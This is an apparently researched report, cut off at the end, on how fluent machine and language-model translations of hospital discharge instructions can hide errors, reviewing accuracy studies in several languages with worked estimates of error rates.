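# How fluent AI output misleads users about its reliability in medical communication

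## Translated medical instructions and the difference between fluent and accurate

Discharge instructions are written directions that tell a patient leaving hospital which medicines to take, which symptoms should bring them back, and when to see a doctor next. If the patient does not read the hospital's language, someone has to translate them. Software can do this in seconds, which is called machine translation whether the software is a dedicated system such as Google Translate or a large language model, a general text-writing AI such as those behind ChatGPT. Doctors and patients use both, and some also use language models to write medical answers from scratch. The output usually reads well but is sometimes wrong, and the reader often cannot tell because he or she knows only one of the two languages.

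Much of the research on this problem comes from the United States, where about 25 million people speak English less than "very well", according to the census estimate in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025).

### Why the instructions so often arrive in English

In *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions*, Austad, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 200 discharge records from one New England hospital between 2017 and 2022, half of them for patients who preferred a language other than English. All the English speakers had instructions in English, but only eight of the other hundred patients had instructions in their own language. Four of those eight spoke Spanish, and none were among the twenty who spoke less common languages, such as Somali or Albanian. Although the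 study covers a single hospital, that hospital serves many patients who prefer other languages and has a national reputation for health equity, so there is little reason to think it is unusually bad.

Jiang, Sats and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the gaps*, found a higher figure when they followed 175 patients through two New York emergency departments. Of the patients who preferred a language other than English, 55% got written instructions in that language, compared with 99% of English speakers. What the hospitals hand out probably explains part of the difference. The New York record system has ready-made sheets for common conditions in Spanish, Chinese and a few other languages. Jiang and colleagues describe these as generic, often lacking in detail and hard for a doctor to edit. The departments had no approved way to get a written translation of anything specific to the patient, and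 some doctors pasted their text into Google Translate.

A ready-made sheet on colds doesn't include instructions for a particular patient, such as coming to the eye clinic at eight on Thursday with records from another hospital. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and adds that most US hospitals can get an interpreter on the phone but often have no way to request a written translation during an emergency visit. Interpreters work with speech in real time, while translators work with documents, as *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) explains. A patient may therefore hear a good explanation at the bedside but go home with written instructions in English.

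At hospitals that do employ translators, Martos and colleagues put the wait at 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances and more commonly several days. Translating can account for very little of that time. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation...* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) timed professional linguists, who needed 17 minutes on average for a text of about 75 words. At that pace, the median set of instructions in the Martos study, 243 words, would take just under an hour. The rest of the delay comes from ordering the work, finding someone who can do it and waiting in a queue. The process also starts late, since doctors tend to write personal instructions shortly before the patient leaves. *Translating Discharge Instructions for Limited English-proficient Families* (Davis, Rosenberg and colleagues) surveyed language-service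 staff at 31 children's hospitals, who reported the same problems: uncommon languages are hard to cover, and families go home before the translation is ready. The realistic alternative to a machine translation is therefore often no translation at all, and any judgment about how much error to tolerate has to start from that comparison.

### Fluency and adequacy

Evaluators have long scored translations on two scales, fluency and adequacy. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, trace this pairing to work by White and colleagues in 1993. Fluency is how natural and grammatical a text is in its own language, regardless of the original. Adequacy is how fully and correctly a translation conveys the original's content. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that the two require different evidence. Anyone who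 knows the target language can judge fluency from the translation alone, but judging adequacy requires comparing the translation with the source.

In an invented example of a fluency error, a doctor writes "take one tablet every morning with food", and the patient reads the equivalent of "take you one tablet at each morning with the foods". The sentence is clumsy, but the patient still takes the right tablet at the right time. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) cites a real adequacy error. A doctor told a patient to "hold" a kidney medicine until speaking to the kidney doctor. In American clinical English, that means to stop taking it for now, but Google Translate rendered it in Chinese as an instruction to keep taking it.

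Readers can spot some adequacy errors but not others. Martos and colleagues list several from real instructions. "Changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry", which is grammatical but so odd that most readers would suspect a mistake. A reminder to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became a reminder to check the "test tube", an error that some parents might miss. In an asthma plan, the line about taking rescue and controller medicines disappeared, leaving only "I do not feel good." A parent who reads that sentence has no sign that the medication instructions are missing.

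Adding information also makes a translation less adequate. Gain and colleagues use the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", in which the proposal may belong to either man. If the target language allows the same ambiguity, a translator who specifies whose proposal it was has added information that is not in the source, and the result can read better than the original.

Fluency and accuracy are still related. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) reports the common view in the field that they are so highly correlated that human annotators can hardly separate them. But the same paper shows that among alternative translations of a single sentence, the most accurate version is not the most fluent one. Readers who take good prose as a sign of a good translation are often right, but a patient is given only one version and has no others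 to compare it with.

### Why the sentences stay smooth when the meaning is lost

Neural machine translation, which Google Translate has used since the late 2010s, relies on a neural network trained specifically to translate. The network writes the translation one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next word based on a numerical representation of the source sentence and the words it has already produced. Those earlier words keep the translation grammatical. For example, only a few continuations make sense in English after "take one tablet every", whatever the source sentence was.

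In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) describe a neural translation system as a language model of the target language, conditioned on the source text. The design does not force the output to account for every source word. When a sentence is unlike anything in the training data, the system's representation of it may contribute almost nothing to the translation, and the words already produced then determine the next ones. Müller and colleagues trained a German–English system on medical text and gave it a line of film dialogue meaning "but be subtle about it". The system returned a well-formed sentence about pharmacokinetic parameters in patients with renal impairment, with a section reference.

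The statistical systems that came before neural ones did have a mechanism for covering the whole source, and they failed more obviously. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared the two types on a German sentence meaning "look around you". A statistical system trained on medical text gave "Schaue by dich around", which is still half German. A neural system trained on the Koran gave "Take heed of your own souls." In another test, neither type correctly translated the German verb for "closed in on". The statistical system left it in German, while the neural one reported that police had "stabbed" the man. Readers can see that the German verb was left untranslated, but they have no hint that the report of a stabbing is false.

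Müller and colleagues also had one annotator score samples of 100 sentences from each type of text, seeing only the translation when judging fluency and both texts when judging adequacy. On the kind of text the systems had trained on, 2% of the neural translations and 1% of the statistical ones were at least partly fluent but inadequate. On unfamiliar kinds of text, the shares were 35% and 4%. The samples were small and the test was deliberately harsh, since systems trained on medical text had to translate scripture and film subtitles. A commercial product trained on far broader data would encounter unfamiliar text less often. The results are therefore better evidence of how neural systems fail than of how often they fail in a hospital.

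Large language models also produce text word by word and can add things that are not in the source. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, studied such additions at a commercial translation company. They range from obvious failures, such as repeating a word endlessly or refusing to translate, to inserting a word or two that suit the context. In one example, an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" was translated into Dutch as North Korea's programme, although the source names no country. Because such guesses are reasonable, both readers and detection software tend to miss them. A model could make a similar guess when translating a discharge sheet that names a drug but not how often to take it.

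Language models can invent whole translations when a language has little training text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested models on translation into English from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. The models did especially badly on medical conversation. In many cases they invented the text for the entire medical conversation set, and some of what they invented was on topic.

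AI translations do not always read well. Martos and colleagues had professional translators score machine and human translations without telling them which was which, and the translators rated the machine text less fluent in all four languages tested. Fluency, and how much it can mislead users, varies by language and system.

### Sender, recipient and reviewer

Whether someone notices a translation error depends on which of the two texts they can read. The sender, usually the clinician, can read only the source, while the recipient, usually the patient or a parent, can read only the translation. A bilingual reviewer can read both. The roles reverse when a patient's Dinka is translated into English, because the doctor is then the recipient.

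A doctor who reads no Somali cannot tell whether a Somali translation is fluent, so the usual claim that smooth prose makes people trust it cannot apply directly. Fluency can still influence the doctor indirectly. The doctor may have seen the same tool produce good Spanish and assume that its Somali is as good. Deng and colleagues warn that users may fail to lower their trust when they switch to a language the software handles worse. The doctor may also run the translation back into English by machine (backtranslation) and be reassured by how well the English reads.

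In interviews with 20 US clinicians, Deng and colleagues found that caution about machine translation had limits. One surgeon used Google Translate only for Spanish, because she could check the Spanish herself. A family doctor used it "out of sheer desperation" on early-morning rounds, after fifteen minutes on hold for an interpreter in a rarer language. That doctor had not been misled about the tool's reliability, but had nobody else to ask.

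Fluency seems most likely to mislead the people who receive translated instructions, because they read the fluent text directly. Xiao and colleagues, however, found that people who didn't know the source language often relied on faulty translations because they had no way to assess them, not because they thought the translations were correct. If that explains their reliance, clumsier wording would not always have protected them. Patients do have some outside evidence, such as what an interpreter told them or what they know about their own illness, but it will not reveal a changed dose of a new drug.

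Only the reviewer can judge whether a translation is adequate, and only by comparing it with the English. When a sentence reads well, the reviewer may not think to check it against the original. A patient who asks a chatbot a medical question in her own language can read every word of the answer, but she has no source text to compare it with, and the check needed is whether the answer is medically true.

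### Relying on text that may be wrong

Researchers distinguish how people feel about a tool from what they do with its output, which is called reliance. Appropriate reliance means using output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is acting on wrong output, like the patient who keeps taking the kidney medicine. Under-reliance is rejecting correct output, which can also cause harm in a hospital because the patient may then go home with a page in English. Accepting everything a good system produces looks like appropriate reliance most of the time, but it isn't, because the user also accepts the system's errors.

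Suppose that one sentence in ten of a translation is wrong, and that 95% of the correct sentences read well. For someone who can read only the translation, the usefulness of fluency as a sign of accuracy then depends on what share of the wrong sentences also read well. The table compares shares of 40% and 95%.

| Out of 1,000 sentences (invented) | 40% of wrong sentences read well | 95% of wrong sentences read well |
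|---|---|---|
| Right, reads well | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong, reads well | 40 | 95 |
| Right, reads badly | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong, reads badly | 60 | 5 |
| Chance that a fluent sentence is wrong | 4.5% | 10% |
| Chance that a clumsy sentence is wrong | 57% | 10% |

For the older sort of failure, shown in the middle column, fluency is a useful sign of accuracy. A fluent sentence is wrong about 4.5% of the time (40 out of 895), less than half the overall rate, and readers have good reason to distrust a clumsy one. In the right-hand column, a fluent sentence is wrong 10% of the time, the same as the overall rate, so readers can't use fluency to judge whether a sentence is accurate.

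Now suppose the recipient accepts what reads well and rejects the rest. In the middle column that rule gives the correct decision on 915 sentences, a little better than the 900 she would get by accepting everything. In the right-hand column it gives 860. She is now worse off than if she had ignored the style, because she throws out 45 good sentences to catch 5 bad ones. (This counts every mistake as equally serious, which no doctor would.)

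Even when fluency is a useful sign of accuracy, a full page of fluent text can carry considerable risk. If errors are independent, the chance that ten fluent sentences include at least one wrong one is about 37% under the middle column's assumptions and 65% under the right-hand column's. These figures also depend on the overall error rate, which patients rarely know and which differs greatly between languages. If half of all sentences are wrong and the middle column's other assumptions hold, a sentence that reads well is wrong about 30% of the time.

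## The San Francisco and Los Angeles emergency department studies

Two groups of doctors, one in San Francisco and one in Los Angeles, have tried to measure the overall error rate of machine translation for emergency department instructions. The San Francisco group published counts in 2019 and 2025, and the Los Angeles paper came out in between. Older figures describe software that Google has since replaced. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* cites a 2014 study by Patil and Davies in which Google Translate got only 57% of medical phrases right, although the phrases were in British English.

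### A hundred sets of instructions from San Francisco

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, collected 100 sets of instructions that emergency clinicians had typed for their patients. They chose extra sets with medication changes and common complaints. The sets contained 647 sentences, 42% of which included medical jargon, according to the team's conference abstract, *Use of the Updated Google Translate Algorithm*. The team used Google Translate to translate all of them into Spanish and Chinese.

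Bilingual translators then put each translation back into English by hand, so the clinicians judging it didn't need to read Spanish or Chinese. Two clinicians compared this English with the original and independently marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate based on its overall content, ignoring differences in wording. A third settled disagreements. Clinicians also rated the potential harm of each inaccurate sentence as clinically nonsignificant, clinically significant or life-threatening. The paper's harm rate combines the last two categories. It reflects the clinicians' opinion of what could happen, since nobody tracked what happened to the patients afterward.

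In Spanish, 53 sentences were wrong (8%) and 15 were potentially harmful (2%). In Chinese, 125 were wrong (19%) and 50 were potentially harmful (8%). Of the Chinese errors, 40% could do significant harm, compared with 28% of the Spanish ones. Medication instructions had the worst results, with 13 of the 82 Chinese sentences about medicines potentially harmful.

These rates are per sentence, but each patient takes home a set of instructions, which averaged six or seven sentences. The 100 sets contained 50 harmful Chinese sentences, or one for every two patients.

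Some of the errors would make a reader stop, such as the translation of "You were seen in the ED today" as a visit to the "education department room". Other errors would be easier to miss. One patient's original instructions were to see the primary care doctor tomorrow for refills, and to seek immediate care for confusion, severe abdominal pain or vomiting. The Chinese version kept every piece of this but muddled the urgency. It gave those warning signs as the reason to visit the family doctor tomorrow for refills, and added "seek medical treatment immediately" at the end.

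One of the 647 sentences was an instruction to "hold" a kidney medicine. Deng and colleagues cite its mistranslation into Chinese. In Spanish, "hold" became "keep", and the clinicians rated both translations life-threatening. Khoong told the reporter Linda Carroll that a patient whose kidney function is already getting worse needs to stop the drug until the kidneys recover.

The error rates include some faithful translations of bad English. One clinician typed "low back stain" for "low back strain", and the translation described a spot on the patient's back. An English reader would have recognized the typo. Spelling and grammar errors predicted inaccurate translation in both languages. The method could also miss errors, because a second translator rechecked only the sentences that the clinicians had marked wrong. If the first translator guessed the meaning of a garbled sentence and wrote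 good English, the clinicians would have passed it and nobody would have checked it again. It is unknown how often this happened.

Khoong and colleagues did not score the translations for fluency, so we cannot tell from their results how many of the 125 Chinese errors were in fluent sentences, which is what a patient would most need to know.

### Twenty common instructions in seven languages

In Los Angeles, Taira and colleagues drew up 20 statements of the kind their emergency department often gives patients, had practising clinicians review them, and translated them into seven languages with Google Translate. Twenty volunteers judged the translations between March 2019 and February 2020. All were native speakers who also read English. The team excluded health workers, interpreters and linguists because it wanted the judgment of ordinary community members.

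Each volunteer read the translations and explained aloud, in English, what each one meant. The main result was whether the translation kept the original's intent. The volunteer then scored fluency, adequacy and meaning from 1 to 5. A doctor or nurse practitioner on the research team chose a severity score based on the volunteer's explanation, with higher scores being better. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Systems for Language Translation of Health Information* (Elliott, Guitard and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study with the same categories, in which 5 meant no effect on care and 3 meant a delay to necessary care.

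| Language | Volunteers | Mean fluency (1–5) | Meaning kept | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5 | 4.8 | 94% | 87.4–97.7% |
| Tagalog | 4 | 4.4 | 90% | 79.5–96.2% |
| Korean | 2 | 3.8 | 82.5% | 67.2–92.7% |
| Chinese | 3 | 4.1 | 81.7% | 69.6–90.5% |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 4.1 | 77.5% | 61.6–89.2% |
| Farsi | 2 | 3.1 | 67.5% | 50.9–81.4% |
| Armenian | 2 | 3.7 | 55% | 38.4–70.7% |

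(The Tagalog figure rests on 60 ratings, although four volunteers should have produced 80. The paper's overall total, 330 correct out of 400, only adds up with 74 out of 80, or 92.5%.)

The intervals are wide and probably should be wider, because the 40 Armenian ratings cover only 20 sentences, each scored by two people, and so carry less information than ratings of 40 separate sentences would. The gap between Armenian and Spanish is too large for this to explain, but the order of Armenian and Farsi could easily be due to chance.

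The fluency ratings offer some evidence on whether readers can tell from the prose that a translation is unreliable. Across the seven languages, fluency and accuracy mostly rise together, with a correlation of about 0.77. But the Armenian and Korean translations read about equally well, and 45% of the Armenian ones lost the meaning, compared with 17.5% of the Korean ones. Each language had two raters, who each used the scale in their own way, so this is only a hint that equally fluent translations can have very different error rates.

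The Armenian translation of "over the counter ibuprofen" told patients to take an anti-tank missile for pain, and the Farsi translation of "do not blow your nose" told them not to explode it. Nobody would act on either. A Chinese error is more worrying because a patient could act on it. The original warned that the patient's level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high and that the patient should take no more of it until a doctor had reviewed the results. The translation replaced Coumadin with soybean both times. The resulting text is strange but grammatical and consistent, and a patient could obey it by giving up tofu while still taking Coumadin.

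The team also found a formatting problem that error counts do not include. Their first Farsi worksheet ran from left to right instead of right to left. The first volunteer could not read it, but a clinician who knew no Farsi would have given it to patients.

The two groups gave different advice based on nearly the same Spanish and Chinese figures. Khoong and colleagues thought Google Translate's Spanish and Chinese translations could supplement written English instructions, with a warning attached. Taira and colleagues, who also had Armenian and Farsi results, concluded that hospitals should not rely on it for patient instructions.

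### Whether patients would spot the errors

The Los Angeles volunteers judged 6% of the Spanish statements and 18% of the Chinese ones inaccurate, compared with 8% and 19% in San Francisco. These results support much less than Taira and colleagues claim. They describe the results as near-identical scoring by community members and professional translators, and as evidence on how patients' perceptions compare with professionals'.

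The San Francisco translators only wrote the English backtranslations, which clinicians then judged. The San Francisco study used real notes with typos and abbreviations, while the Los Angeles study used 20 tidy statements, so their similar percentages do not show that laypeople and professionals would pick out the same errors. The Los Angeles figure for Chinese comes from three volunteers, and the confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 10% to 30%.

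The volunteers were also bilingual, and to score each translation they compared it with the English, which a patient who reads only Chinese cannot do.

The first step, reading the translation and explaining it, resembles what a patient does. But it measures what the reader understood, not whether the reader noticed a mistake. One volunteer might have believed the soybean sentence and explained that the patient should stop eating soybeans. Another might have said that the sentence made no sense. The team would have correctly recorded a translation error in both cases, lowering the accuracy rate by the same amount, although only the first volunteer was fooled. To separate the two cases, the researchers would have had to ask each volunteer, before any comparison with the English, whether something looked wrong.

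Knowing English may also have helped the volunteers, since an English speaker can guess that an odd phrase about wind and noses began as "blow your nose". The volunteers had lived in the United States for 23 years on average, and the researchers expected recent immigrants, people who read only one language and people with limited literacy to do worse.

Ordinary readers got the wrong meaning, or none, from nearly a fifth of the Chinese statements and almost half of the Armenian ones, so the errors were more than minor faults that only a professional would object to.

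A small test in Seattle came closer to what a patient sees. Jessica Jue, a doctor at Harborview Medical Center, worked with the hospital's translators, who had to translate machine-translated text without seeing the English originals. They found nonsensical phrases and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, from both ChatGPT and Google Translate. So people who see only the translation can notice some errors, but the test could not reveal errors that made sense. This research rarely involves patients themselves. Elliott and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI translation of health information for the public and found one that involved members of the public and none that involved patients.

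### GPT-4 against Google Translate

Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), with Khoong as a co-author, studied the question again in San Francisco in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*. They compared Google Translate with ChatGPT-4 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, using a method close to that of the 2019 study. According to Farrell (2025), in *Harnessing Generative AI to Improve Patient Communication and Reduce Disparities*, the team took 50 sets of emergency instructions, had professional translators translate the output back into English, and had clinicians look for errors and potential harm.

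GPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese, and their accuracy was similar in Spanish. For Chinese, an early report, Khoong's 2024 conference poster *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, gives 94.6% for GPT and 89.5% for Google, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018). In Russian, GPT-4 reached about 89% and Google about 80%, according to *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpretation in health care by Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026). GPT-4 therefore mistranslated about half as many sentences as Google in both Chinese and Russian.

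Even when accuracy per sentence is high, many patients get an error somewhere in their instructions, and Kong and colleagues found inaccuracies in full sets of instructions. The 2019 sets averaged about 6.5 sentences. If the newer sets were as long and errors fell independently, the Chinese figures would leave about 70% of GPT-4's sets and 49% of Google's error-free. The Russian figures would give 47% and 23%. These estimates are rough and probably too low, because errors are likely to cluster in badly written notes, which would leave more sets without errors.

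Kokorelias and colleagues report a potential for clinical harm in no more than 6% of instruction sets. The 2019 figures of 2% and 8% are shares of sentences, so they measure something different. The 6% also comes from a small sample, three of 50 sets, and has a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%.

It is unclear why Russian did worse. Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the clinicians' complicated sentences, which had many clauses and unusual uses of words, and doubt that it reflects how widely Russian is spoken. But the same English sentences were translated into Spanish and Chinese, so complexity can't be the whole explanation unless it causes more trouble in Russian. The ranking of languages also varies across studies. In *ChatGPT May Improve Access to Language-Concordant Care*, Dzuali, Seiger and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT on patient education materials.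 Russian looked promising, while Mandarin needed more work.

### How much of the change is better software

| | 2019, San Francisco | 2021, Los Angeles | 2025, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 100 real sets | 20 common statements | 50 real sets |
| Software | Google Translate | Google Translate | Google Translate, GPT-4 |
| Rendered back into English by | Translators, in writing | Volunteers, aloud | Translators, in writing |
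| Spanish errors | 8% | 6% | 10% or less for both |
| Chinese errors | 19% | 18% | Google 10.5%, GPT-4 5.4% |
| Potential harm | 2% (Spanish) and 8% (Chinese) of sentences | Average score only | Up to 6% of sets |

The 2025 comparison of GPT-4 with Google Translate is the safest evidence of better software, because both systems translated the same texts and were scored the same way. For example, Farrell reports that GPT-4 correctly translated "hold" into Russian in the instruction about kidney medicine, while Google Translate still produced an instruction to continue. Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, credit language models with using the context of a whole passage and handling specialised vocabulary more precisely. For "hold", vocabulary seems the likelier reason, because the sentence already mentions waiting to speak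 to the kidney doctor. A system that could handle the clinical usage would not need the rest of the page.

Google's Chinese error rate also fell, from 19% to 10.5%. Much of this is probably real progress, since the same group used much the same method on the same kind of text. The kidney sentence appears in both studies, which suggests that some of the 2019 instructions were reused. Still, the 50 sets may have been easier than the original 100, and the new panel of clinicians may have been more lenient about what counts as accurate. Having one panel score the old and new translations together, without knowing which was which, would show how much of the drop came from better translation.

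In Spanish, the overall figures show no clear progress. Google's translations were already 92% accurate in 2019, and "at least 90%" could mean improvement, no change or a slight decline. Later evidence on language models is encouraging. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 emergency instructions accurate. But they read the Spanish directly, which is a different test from the one that produced the 2019 error rate.

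The harm figures for Chinese, 8% in 2019 and 6% in 2025, are not directly comparable because the first is a share of sentences and the second a share of sets. For only 6% of the 2019 Chinese sets to contain a harmful error, all 50 harmful sentences would have had to fall in six sets. That is more than eight per set, and the average set had fewer than seven sentences. The true 2019 share of sets was almost certainly much higher than 6%. If harmful errors had occurred independently, about 41% of Chinese sets and 14% of Spanish sets would have contained one. The fall in Chinese was therefore probably large, provided that the clinicians in 2025 judged harm about as strictly. The case for improvement is weaker in Spanish, because all 15 harmful sentences could have fallen in six sets.

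The Los Angeles results add little evidence about change over time. The team tested Google Translate at about the same time as the first San Francisco study, and the lower Spanish error rate in Los Angeles could come from cleaner English, different raters or chance. The Los Angeles study's average severity scores also cannot be converted into a share of harmful translations.

The 2025 San Francisco study has no new figures for Armenian and Farsi, the languages with the worst results. Brewster and colleagues tested Armenian again in 2025, but they used ChatGPT-4o and included family caregivers among the raters, so any difference between their scores and the earlier 55% could come from the software, the raters, or both. The San Francisco figures for GPT-4 are also out of date, since newer models have replaced it.

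## The Seattle Children's Hospital comparison in four languages

Martos and colleagues compared machine and professional translations of the same instructions at Seattle Children's Hospital. They tested Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, the hospital's four most common languages after English. The San Francisco and Los Angeles teams scored only machine translations, so their figures cannot show how many errors a hospital would avoid by paying a translator. Seattle Children's had a practical reason to make the comparison because, as Healthcare Brew (2024) reported in October 2024, it hoped to try the software on real patients' documents within a year, with human translators still checking the results.

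### Choosing the software

The hospital first compared two Microsoft products, a neural machine translation system and a large language model. Its language staff preferred the translation system's output, although they had seen only two sets of instructions per language. The informatics leaders, who would have helped introduce the software, also strongly preferred the translation system. They worried that a language model would hallucinate, or invent content, and they wanted to be cautious with anything a family would read.

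Neural systems also invent content, as when one turned a line of film dialogue into a statement about kidney patients. Later evidence suggests that each type of software has its own weakness. *OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash with a large neural system called NLLB. The test text was a World Health Organization course on hand hygiene, in languages with little training text, including Somali and Armenian. Gemini's translations were closer to the professional ones. Merx and colleagues used another language model to classify the errors, and it found fewer mistranslations but more omissions in Gemini's output. Gemini's lead came from processing the whole document at once, and the two systems were about equal when they worked one sentence at a time.

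No human checked those error counts, and NLLB is not the system that Seattle used. Still, the hospital may have given up some accuracy in Somali by avoiding language models. It may also have reduced omissions, which a family has little chance of noticing.

The Seattle team also tried to improve the neural system by giving it 1,917 patient-education documents that professionals had translated into Spanish, 433 into Vietnamese and 216 into Chinese. The vendor did not offer this option for Somali. Bilingual staff compared output from the adapted and standard systems without knowing which was which, and found an improvement only in Vietnamese. The team therefore used the adapted system for Vietnamese and the standard one for the other three languages.

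### How the scoring worked

Martos and colleagues took 34 sets of discharge instructions, ranging from 76 to 1,177 words, that the hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024. Most of the text came from templates, and only six sets were entirely free text, so the results apply better to template wording than to what doctors type themselves. The team divided the documents into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Translators from an outside company and the neural system each translated every section into all four languages.

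Two other professional translators per language scored the translations. Each scored both versions of about half the sections, but not the two versions of a section in a row. They saw the English beside each translation but were not told whether a person or a machine had produced it. They scored each translation from 1 to 5, with 5 the best, on fluency, adequacy, meaning and the severity of any errors. "Meaning" covered the substance of the original, including its connotations. If a translator was unsure how an error could affect a patient, two pediatricians decided.

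Martos and colleagues counted errors with a severity score of 1, 2 or 3 as clinically impactful. A score of 1 meant that the error could harm the patient, 2 that it could impair care and 3 that it could delay care. The error that changed "feeding tube" to "test tube" scored 1, and "changes in poetry" scored 2. An unintelligible word in place of "limping", in a list of reasons to call the cardiologist, scored 3. "Excessive sleeping" for "lethargy" scored 4, so it did not count as clinically impactful.

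The scale does not measure whether a parent would notice an error, so "changes in poetry" and the test tube error each count as one clinically impactful error.

### Errors by language

| | Fluency, machine | Fluency, professional | Sections with a clinically impactful error, machine | Same, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.82 | 4.20 | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 3.01 | 3.70 | 41% | 14% |
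| Chinese | 3.02 | 3.91 | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 2.08 | 3.79 | 92% | 13% |

In Spanish, the machine and the professionals each had 10 bad sections out of 148. In Somali, the machine had 136 and the professionals 19.

Before the study, the researchers and the hospital's language staff agreed that a gap of less than 0.2 points on the five-point scale would be too small to matter. The machine's Spanish translations met that standard for adequacy and severity, narrowly missed it for meaning, and clearly failed it for fluency. In the other three languages, the machine's translations failed it on all four scores.

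The Chinese result looks far worse than the one from San Francisco in 2025, where about 10% of Google's sentences and 5% of GPT-4's were inaccurate. Part of the difference comes from counting errors by section rather than by sentence. If a section holds four sentences, the 8% of Chinese sentences that the 2019 study rated potentially harmful would put a harmful error in about 28% of sections. The San Francisco clinicians also judged a translator's English version of the text, while the Seattle translators read the Chinese itself. The Seattle translators were strict with professional translations too, finding a clinically impactful error in 20% of the Chinese sections. The gap between 52% and 20% is more trustworthy than either figure alone because the same person scored both versions of each section.

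### Whether the wording gave the errors away

The Spanish machine translations read worse than the professional ones but were no more harmful, so a parent who trusted the smoother version would have been no safer on average. These results don't fit the idea that fluency hides error, under which machine translations should read about as well as professional ones but contain more mistakes.

Across the four languages, the machine's output had more errors where it was less fluent. The Somali output was both the most dangerous and the hardest to read. This pattern would help readers, because they could treat bad prose as a warning, but four languages with different scorers are too few to estimate the relationship precisely.

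The scoring may have produced some of this pattern. A translator who has just marked a section down for clumsy wording may judge its errors more harshly. Martos and colleagues acknowledge that clumsy wording may also have revealed which version came from the machine. The Spanish scores suggest that any such effect was not large, because the translators marked the machine translation down for fluency but hardly at all for severity.

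Among the translations that read moderately well, fluency was a poor indicator of how often clinically impactful errors occurred. The machine translations into Spanish and the professional translations into Chinese, Somali and Vietnamese all had average fluency scores between 3.7 and 3.9, but the share of sections with a clinically impactful error was 7% for Spanish, 20% for Chinese, 13% for Somali and 14% for Vietnamese. Different people scored each language, so some of this variation may reflect the scorers.

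Average fluency scores don't show whether the harmful passages read well, which is what a parent needs to know. The machine's Chinese text had a mean fluency of 3.02, with a wide spread. Those figures are consistent with all 77 harmful sections scoring 4 for fluency, or with none of them doing so. If all 77 did, a Chinese reader who trusted fluent passages would have trusted the harmful ones. In Spanish, all ten harmful sections could have been perfectly fluent.

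Somali is different because its fluency scores were uniformly low. The mean was 2.08, with a confidence interval of 1.98 to 2.18, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean. Here it implies that no more than about 15 of the 148 sections scored 4 or 5, so at least 121 of the 136 harmful sections scored 3 or less. A parent reading the Somali would usually have had some sign that the text was faulty, but no way to recover what the English said.

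Even a full list of section scores would leave some doubt, because each score covers several sentences. The test tube sentence is grammatical, even if the sentences around it read badly.

### From sections to whole documents

As in San Francisco, a document is more likely to contain an error than a single section is. The 148 sections came from 34 documents, an average of about 4.35 each. In the machine's Spanish translations, 138 of the 148 sections had no clinically impactful error. If errors fall independently, an average document has about a 74% chance of having none (138/148 raised to the power of 4.35), so about 26% of documents would have at least one. Martos and colleagues found at least one in 8 of the 34, or 23.5%.

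The table applies the same calculation to the other languages and to the professionals.

| Documents with a clinically impactful error | Machine, expected | Machine, found | Professional, expected | Professional, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 90% | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| Chinese | 96% | 88% | 61% | 59% |
| Somali | nearly 100% | 97% | 45% | 32% |

The study found fewer affected documents than expected in every case. Errors may cluster in difficult documents, leaving more of the others without any. The calculation also treats every document as average in length, which raises the expected share of affected documents. At the Spanish error rate, a document with one section has a 7% chance of containing an error. The longest document must have had about 15 sections or more, so its chance was at least 65%.

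The Spanish results differ depending on whether errors are counted by section or by document. The machine and the professionals had the same rate of bad sections, with ten each, but the machine's were spread over eight documents and the professionals' over four. Twice as many families would therefore have received a faulty document from the machine. With only 34 documents, chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.22), so it remains unclear whether machine translation affects more Spanish-speaking families.

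### Errors in the professional translations

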